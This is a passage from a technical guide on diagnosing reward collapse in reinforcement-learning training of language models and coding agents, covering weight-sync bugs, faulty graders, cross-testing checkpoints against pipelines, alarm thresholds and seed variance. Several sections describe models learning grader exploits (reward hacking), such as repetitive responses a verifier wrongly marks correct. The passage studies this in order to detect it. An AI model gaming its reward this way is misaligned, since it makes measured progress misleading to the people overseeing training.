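Verma describes a reported TRL issue in which the generator did not receive the trainer's new weights after waking from a memory-saving sleep mode. The reward never changed, and the software gave no warning.

If the generator never receives the trainer's updated weights, every batch comes from the starting model, however far the trainer's copy has moved. If the trainer also recomputes the old probabilities from its own weights, the importance ratio starts at 1 on each batch, so clipping does not protect against the growing staleness. The reward curve looks as it would if the task were too hard, but the gap between the generator's and the trainer's log-probabilities grows with each update. The held-out score of saved checkpoints may also change while the training reward stays flat, because the checkpoints come from the trainer.

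A transfer can also damage the weights. Verma lists a reported case in which the generator produced gibberish after its first weight update, which would make the reward collapse almost immediately. To check for both faults, an engineer can compute the probabilities of a fixed piece of text in both programs after each transfer. The probabilities should change as training proceeds and should be nearly the same in both programs.

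### Signs of a software fault

A sudden change in reward just after a team deploys a new grader, sandbox image or library suggests a software fault. The timing isn't conclusive, because deploying often means restarting the run, which may also reorder the prompts or reset the optimiser. A policy can also collapse within a few steps without any software change.

Grouping failures by machine, dataset and tool can reveal a fault that the average hides. Suppose 64 machines each grade 128 responses, and one gives zero to everything. If 60 per cent of responses are correct, the average reward falls only from 0.60 to 0.59, but the broken machine's average is zero. A difference between machines is good evidence of a fault if the system assigns work at random, but weaker evidence if long jobs always go to the same machines. Failures may cluster in one dataset only because its problems are harder, or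 in one tool because the policy has started to call it incorrectly.

A fault present from the first step causes no sudden change during training. For a new run with a flat reward, Verma suggests checking whether responses finish, whether the extractor finds their answers and whether rewards vary within groups. A task that is too hard can also give every response a reward of zero. Reading some responses or running a few known correct answers through the grader helps tell this apart from a fault.

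An old checkpoint is a useful control because its weights haven't changed. If it now scores clearly worse on the same prompts and settings than it did when the team saved it, something in the software has changed. Re-grading its saved responses tests the grader alone, while generating new ones also tests the prompts, tools and sandboxes. This comparison can't reveal a fault that already existed when the team saved the checkpoint. It may also miss one that appears only under heavy load, such as the full disks in the KwaiKAT team's system.

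Timeouts and malformed tool calls can increase because the software is failing or because a damaged policy is writing endless loops and broken commands. Replaying the failed attempts on a healthy machine with a longer time limit helps separate the two causes. Attempts that now succeed had received false zeros, while those that fail again were probably the policy's fault. The replayed attempts should come from the start of the decline, because by the end false zeros may have damaged the policy and made its failures genuine.

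## Working out which failure caused a crash

When a reward curve falls, the model may have got worse, the measurement may have changed, or both may have happened. Rescoring an old checkpoint tests only the measurement. A fuller test scores one checkpoint from before the crash and one from after it, each through both the old and new pipelines. The pipeline is everything between a prompt and its recorded reward, including the chat template, generator, tools, sandbox and grader. This test follows from the definitions of model and measurement and isn't a published standard.

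### Crossing checkpoints with pipelines

Suppose accuracy falls from 60 to 30 per cent in the same week that a team updates its software. The team runs the old and new models through both the old and new pipelines, using the same 400 prompts and sampling settings each time. Each row of the table gives the four scores, in per cent, that one explanation predicts.

| What happened | Old model, old pipeline | New model, old pipeline | Old model, new pipeline | New model, new pipeline |
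|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model changed | 60 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Only the measurement changed | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Both changed | 60 | 45 | 40 | 30 |

In the last row, the model's true accuracy has dropped from 60 to 45 per cent, and the new grader also rejects a third of correct answers. Changing the model lowers the score by 15 points in the old pipeline and 10 in the new one, an average of 12.5. Changing the pipeline lowers it by an average of 17.5, and the two averages add up to the full 30-point drop.

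With one response to each of 400 prompts, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The software also adds some variation. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated one checkpoint of a coding agent four times, and the scores differed by up to 2.4 points. Excluding tasks lost to software failures reduced that difference to 0.8 points.

If all four scores stay near 60, the cause is probably something the test leaves out. The mix of training prompts may have changed, or a fault may appear only under the full load of a training run.

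Scores can also drop because the new grader correctly rejects an exploit that the old one accepted. If the model had learned such an exploit, both checkpoints would score 60 in the old pipeline and 30 in the new one, just as they would with a broken grader. Testing a third checkpoint, from before the exploit spread, can separate the two explanations. A broken grader would probably lower its score too, but a sound, stricter one would leave it roughly the same.

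A change in the model does not rule out a software fault either, because the test covers the path from prompt to reward but not the trainer. A wrong loss mask, or a mismatch between the generator's and the trainer's probabilities, damages the weights, so the scores would match the first row.

### Tests for a model that has changed

If the model has changed, the next step is to find out why. The first tests are the ones that require the least work, because they use responses and checkpoints the team should already have.

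The first check is to regrade responses saved during the steps before the fall, using a grader that played no part in training. If the independent score began falling before the reward did, the run had a proxy failure before it crashed. If the two fell together, a proxy failure is less likely, unless both graders accept the same exploit.

The next things to check are the spread of rewards within groups and the solve rate on each prompt. A rise in all-wrong groups before the reward falls suggests an exploration failure, as does a drop in pass@k on fixed prompts while single-attempt accuracy holds. A growing share of zero-variance groups isn't enough for that diagnosis. In a healthy run by Du and colleagues, that share rose from 44.7 to 51.4 per cent between the first and last passes through the tasks, because the agent had learned to solve more of them every time. Entropy can look normal throughout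 such a failure, so the mutual information between prompts and reasoning is also worth checking.

The third test is to run the saved rollouts through the trainer with the same weights that generated them, and compare the resulting token probabilities with those the generator recorded. A large gap points to the software. If the gap is small, the next step is to repeat the calculation with weights from a few updates later. Very large probability ratios would then point to a policy failure. The usual average KL can't replace this test, since it stayed nearly flat in one of the VeXact comparisons while the reward fell by half.

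Du and colleagues describe a bug that this comparison would catch. An early version of their routing replay shifted every expert choice by one token. The correlation between the two programs' probabilities was 0.750 with this bug, 0.995 with replay off, and 0.999 with replay working properly. Replay appeared to be running normally, so checking that it was on would not have revealed the bug.

The fourth test, for PPO runs, is to take a batch from before the reward fell and average the return minus the critic's prediction at each token position. Explained variance is a poor substitute because constant errors in the critic's predictions don't affect it.

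The last test, which takes the most compute, is to restart training from the latest checkpoint whose held-out score was normal. One run should change a single setting, chosen based on the earlier tests, and another should change nothing. Both need the saved optimiser state and the same order of prompts. If only the unchanged run crashes, across several seeds, the setting matters. If both crash, the checkpoint may already contain the damage, so an earlier one is worth trying. If neither crashes, the original crash may have depended on chance.

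The table summarises the five families. Pipeline failure has two rows because a fault in grading can leave the model intact at first, while a fault in the update damages it directly.

| Family | Measured reward | Held-out score | Most telling signal | Common false lead | Decisive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Falls | Falls too | Extreme ratios or malformed outputs before the reward falls | A gradient spike that came after the damage | Restart with fresher rollouts or smaller steps, one change at a time |
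| Exploration | Usually flat or rising | Flat, with lower pass@k | More all-wrong groups, or reasoning that ignores the prompt | Low entropy, which healthy runs also show | Compare pass@k and single-attempt accuracy on fixed prompts |
| Critic | Falls, often early | Falls too | Biased predictions at early tokens while the policy is still healthy | High explained variance | Restart with a pretrained critic and the same policy |
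| Proxy | Rises or holds | Stalls or falls | Growing gap between two graders on the same responses | A rising reward that looks like progress | Regrade responses from successive checkpoints and read the disagreements |
| Pipeline, in grading | Often falls suddenly | Holds if its grader is unaffected | An old checkpoint scores lower than it used to | A task that seems too hard | Cross checkpoints with pipelines |
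| Pipeline, in the update | Falls | Falls too | Generator and trainer disagree at the same weights | Flat average KL | Restart with the fault removed, such as with exact kernels |

These are typical patterns, and a single run can match more than one row. The held-out column is for runs where validation uses a different grader from training. If validation uses the training verifier, a grading fault will lower both the training and held-out scores.

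### A coding agent that stopped using its tools

Du and colleagues also describe a collapsed run to which these tests can be applied. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on 449 programming tasks, which it worked on through OpenHands, a program that lets a model edit files and run commands. Over 29 logged steps, validation reward fell from 0.230 to 0.014. The table compares averages over the first five steps with averages over the last five.

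| Measurement | First five steps | Last five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.351 | 0.050 |
| Turns per attempt | 18.9 | 0.96 |
| Tokens per attempt | 12,170 | 2,276 |
| Tokens per turn | 650 | 2,397 |
| Entropy | 0.134 | 0.230 |
| KL term in the loss | 0.0046 | 0.130 |
| Agreement between generator and trainer | 0.995 | 0.970 |
| Gradient norm | 0.31 | 0.034 |

The model had stopped calling tools. In a typical late attempt, it instead wrote its shell commands as code blocks in an ordinary message. This explains why each turn grew longer while the attempt as a whole shrank to about a fifth of its former length.

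Validation reward fell, so a harder mix of training tasks is an unlikely cause. The fall also doesn't fit the usual proxy failure, in which the measured reward stays high. The run compared attempts within groups, so it had no critic that could fail. Entropy rose, so an ordinary loss of entropy wasn't the cause. That leaves a policy failure, perhaps with a pipeline fault contributing.

Setup failures affected at most 1.6 per cent of attempts between steps 17 and 28. Even if all of those attempts would otherwise have succeeded, the failures would have lowered the average reward by only 0.016. But this figure doesn't cover the first 16 steps, and the number of turns had already halved by step 17, from 18.9 to 9.0, so a setup fault could still have started the decline. Rescoring the starting model in the software as it stood at the end of the run would help test this, as would the setup-failure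 rate for the earlier steps.

In other runs by Du and colleagues, software faults closely resembled this collapse. In one, all 1,024 attempts ended after a single turn because the software couldn't parse the model's tool calls. In another, validation reward fell from 0.556 to 0.150, but only 60 of 172 attempts reached the grader. If the others counted as zero, about 26 of the 60 (43 per cent) succeeded, so the missing attempts account for most of the fall. The remaining difference, between 43 and 56 per cent, is about two standard errors, so it could be chance, or the model could also have got slightly worse.

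The researchers leave open whether disagreement between the generator and the trainer helped cause the collapse or resulted from it. The timing suggests it was a result, since their analysis puts the end of learning at step 17, but agreement first fell below 0.95 at step 21 and reached its lowest value, 0.851, at step 22. Agreement then partly recovered while the reward stayed low. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a few badly mismatched tokens can do harm while barely changing an average over all tokens.

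The gradient norm may also help identify the failure. Its average fell ninefold, but its linear trend over the whole run was slightly upward, which the analysis treated as noise. Both can be true only if the norm was high in the second half of the run before it fell. A linear trend does not show such a peak, and a peak around steps 16 to 24 would be consistent with a destructive update. The values for each step would show whether the peak came before or after the model stopped calling tools.

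A diagnostic tool in the training software wrote this analysis. Du and colleagues edited only its formatting and checked each claim against the raw attempts. That check is good reason to trust the tool's description of what the model did, but it can't confirm a causal argument. The tool dismissed infrastructure failures on the strength of the 1.6 per cent figure, even though that figure doesn't cover the first half of the decline. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their diagnoses identify plausible causes without verifying them.

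Another test would be to convert the late shell commands into valid tool calls and run them. If they solved tasks about as often as before the crash, the model would have lost the calling format but kept its programming skill, much as the small Qwen models did in Hao and colleagues' experiments.

### How far to trust a warning threshold

In the book, Verma claims that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. Verma suggests intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps in a row, and considers the policy too far from the reference when KL exceeds about 0.5. These numbers come from Verma's own runs on one or a few GPUs, and Verma calls them starting points that each team should check for itself.

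The claimed warning time fits slow failures best. Verma describes runs that train steadily for about 80 steps while entropy falls, then collapse. But the same book lists faster failures. Giving GSPO the clipping range meant for GRPO breaks training on the first step, and exploding ratios in a mixture-of-experts model can break it in under 50 steps. In the *Stop Summation* run, the collapse came only four steps after the first odd readings.

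The entropy floor doesn't transfer well either. In the coding-agent run, average entropy rose from 0.134 to 0.230, and neither value would have triggered the alarm. In Pu and colleagues' AppWorld experiments, a variant that ended below the floor, at 0.093, scored ten points higher on unseen tasks than one that ended at 0.156. Mei and colleagues proposed a floor of 0.70 for their own model, seven times Verma's. Normal entropy depends on the model, the task and the sampling temperature, so a drop from a run's own early level is probably more informative than any fixed threshold.

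Combining two signals may reduce false alarms. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a research agent that searches the web and inspects images. They diagnosed a collapse only when entropy kept falling and the reward had stopped improving. This avoids stopping a run just because the model is becoming more confident in methods that work. However, a model that has learned all it can from its tasks will also show both signals.

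Other thresholds warn too late to prevent the damage. Du and colleagues point out that an alarm set at an agreement of 0.95 would have gone off eight steps before they stopped the collapsed run. This would have saved some computation, but learning had ended four steps before the alarm. The alarm would have given no false alarms in their three successful runs, where agreement never fell below 0.989.

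*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* measured how closely each gradient's direction matched that of the one before. In runs with a learning rate well above the safe limit, alignment was unusually close for much of the short time before they crashed. In runs just above the limit, alignment dropped to the level of a healthy run and rose again only near the crash, so low alignment did not mean a run was safe.

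An alarm threshold also needs testing on runs that succeeded. Suppose 10 runs in 100 crash, and an alarm sounds in 8 of those and in 18 of the 90 healthy ones. It catches 80 per cent of crashes, but only 8 of its 26 alarms are right. An engineer who calibrated it only on failed runs would never see the 18 false alarms. A team can replay the logs of its own healthy and crashed runs to count false alarms and measure the warning time. Until it has done so, an alarm justifies saving a checkpoint and starting the tests that need little compute, but it is weak grounds for stopping the run.

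### How one failure leads to another

By the time a reward curve has fallen, the original fault may be hard to see. In the *Stop Summation* run, long and repetitive responses appeared for some time before the collapse. Until step 360, they were more common among responses the verifier marked wrong, and training stayed stable. Training became unstable when the verifier began marking such responses correct. An engineer who looked only at step 365 would see a damaged policy and might lower the learning rate. The responses saved at steps 361 to 364 would show that a proxy failure came first.

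That run also had a second grader, a reward model that scored each reasoning step. It could have penalised the repetition, but its training data contained no examples of this pattern.

In the coding-agent run, the chain went in the other direction. Once the model had stopped calling tools, nearly every group contained only failures. Two of the last three steps had no partially solved group, so the rewards provided no signal for recovery and the KL penalty dominated the update. An engineer who saw only those steps might diagnose an exploration failure and look for easier tasks. The same thing happened in BS-5, the stress-test round by Mei and colleagues, after its destructive update.

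A timeline showing when each signal left its normal range helps to find the first link in the causal chain. The earliest changes deserve the most attention. The timeline is only as precise as the measurements. If a team takes a held-out score every 50 steps, a fall recorded at step 300 could have begun at any point after step 250, so it can't be placed before or after a gradient spike at step 270. Smoothing a curve also delays its apparent fall. The first signal to move may only be the most sensitive one, so the timeline can suggest which causes to test but can't prove one.

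### Crashes that do not come back

Before crediting a remedy, an engineer needs to know how often the crash happens without it. The Gemma crash in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* did not recur when the researchers repeated the run with the same seeds. According to the paper, such collapses happened only occasionally in this setup. If the researchers had also changed the learning rate before the second run, they could easily have believed that the original rate had caused the crash.

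Runs with the same seed can still differ, because a seed fixes random choices, such as the order of the data, but not the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared post-training runs with the same starting model, seed and division of work among processors. In short tests, their losses matched for two steps and differed from the third step on. Reinforcement learning can magnify such a difference, because a tiny change in a probability can change one sampled token. The rest of that response then changes, and the next update uses different text.

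*Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) gives an example from outside language models. It studied world models, which learn to predict how an environment responds to actions. One seed collapsed on an RTX 3080 graphics card but not on an RTX 5090, and the paper doesn't identify which difference was responsible. Five of eight seeds run with identical code collapsed. At that rate, a single rerun has a 37.5 per cent chance of avoiding collapse even if nothing has been fixed.

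If a crash affects a share q of runs, the chance that n unchanged runs all stay healthy is (1 − q)^n. If a crash affects half of runs, five healthy runs after a change are fairly good evidence that the change helped, because five unchanged runs would all stay healthy only about 3 per cent of the time. If it affects a quarter of runs, 11 healthy runs are needed to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

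Other crashes are much more regular. The confidence-calibration paper also trained two Llama models, and both collapsed under every reward scheme tried (four for the smaller model, eight for the larger), so any particular scheme is an unlikely cause. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, three seeds crashed at the same recorded point at each of four learning rates. The actual crash points may differ slightly, because the researchers recorded each crash to the nearest transfer of new weights to the generator, which happened only once every 32 updates. Even so, crashes this regular allow a fair test of a remedy with far fewer runs than irregular ones would.

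When an experiment uses too few seeds, the cause of a crash can remain unclear. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) trained models to give safe answers, using several kinds of safety judge. In one Llama run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the safety score fell to 0.429 shortly after step 100. The paper says that GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, the seed, or both could have caused this collapse and another deep one. Training with each judge on the same five or ten seeds would help separate the two possible causes.

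### Why a working remedy does not prove the cause

Even when crashes follow a regular pattern, a remedy may only delay them. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* found that the time to a crash was inversely proportional to the learning rate. With new weights sent to the generator every 32 updates, a small Llama model crashed after 32 updates at a learning rate of 0.000001 and after 320 at a tenth of that rate. An engineer who lowered the learning rate this way and watched for only 200 updates would have seen steady improvement and could have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

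At a slightly lower rate, 0.00000008, training ran for about 1,400 updates without crashing. The researchers could distinguish prevention from delay only because they kept training well past the point where a delayed crash would have been expected. If a remedy cuts the learning rate by some factor, the test should run for clearly more than that factor times the time the original run took to crash.

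A remedy can also prevent a crash by interrupting a later step in the failure, leaving the original fault in place. In the *Stop Summation* run, either a stricter verifier or a much lower learning rate might have prevented the collapse. The lower rate would slow the damage, but the verifier would still reward repetition. If lowering the rate worked, the engineer could wrongly conclude that the original fault was an unstable optimiser, and the exploit could return in a longer run.

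The cause is even harder to find when several things change at once. When Tai and colleagues detected a collapse, they went back to an earlier checkpoint, strengthened the entropy bonus and lowered the learning rate. Validation improved afterwards, but when the agent was scored five steps after the restart, it was also allowed up to 75 tool turns, as part of a plan to raise the limit during training. Any of these changes, or the restart itself, could have contributed to the recovery. Separating the effects of the entropy bonus and the learning rate would take four restarts from the same checkpoint with the same turn limit, changing neither setting, only the entropy bonus, only the learning rate, and both.

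Conversely, a remedy that fails doesn't always rule out the cause it targets. For the larger Llama model, the confidence-calibration researchers capped the gradient norm at 0.01 to rule out trouble from large gradients, and all eight runs still collapsed. But they used AdamW, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size. If the cap shrinks every gradient by about the same factor, that division cancels most of the effect, and the weights move almost as far as before. Overly large updates could therefore still have caused the collapse.

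Putting the suspected cause back gives stronger evidence. If removing a fault stops the crash, and adding the same fault to a healthy run produces the crash across several seeds, the link is unlikely to be a coincidence. Ding did this in a small Transformer by removing and then restoring the direction that all the problems shared. An engineer who suspects false zeros from a sandbox could run the same test by giving zeros to a matching share of correct responses in a healthy run. The zeros should go to the same kinds of response that the sandbox was suspected of mis-scoring, such as those with slow commands, because zeros spread at random would mostly slow learning and might not reproduce the crash.
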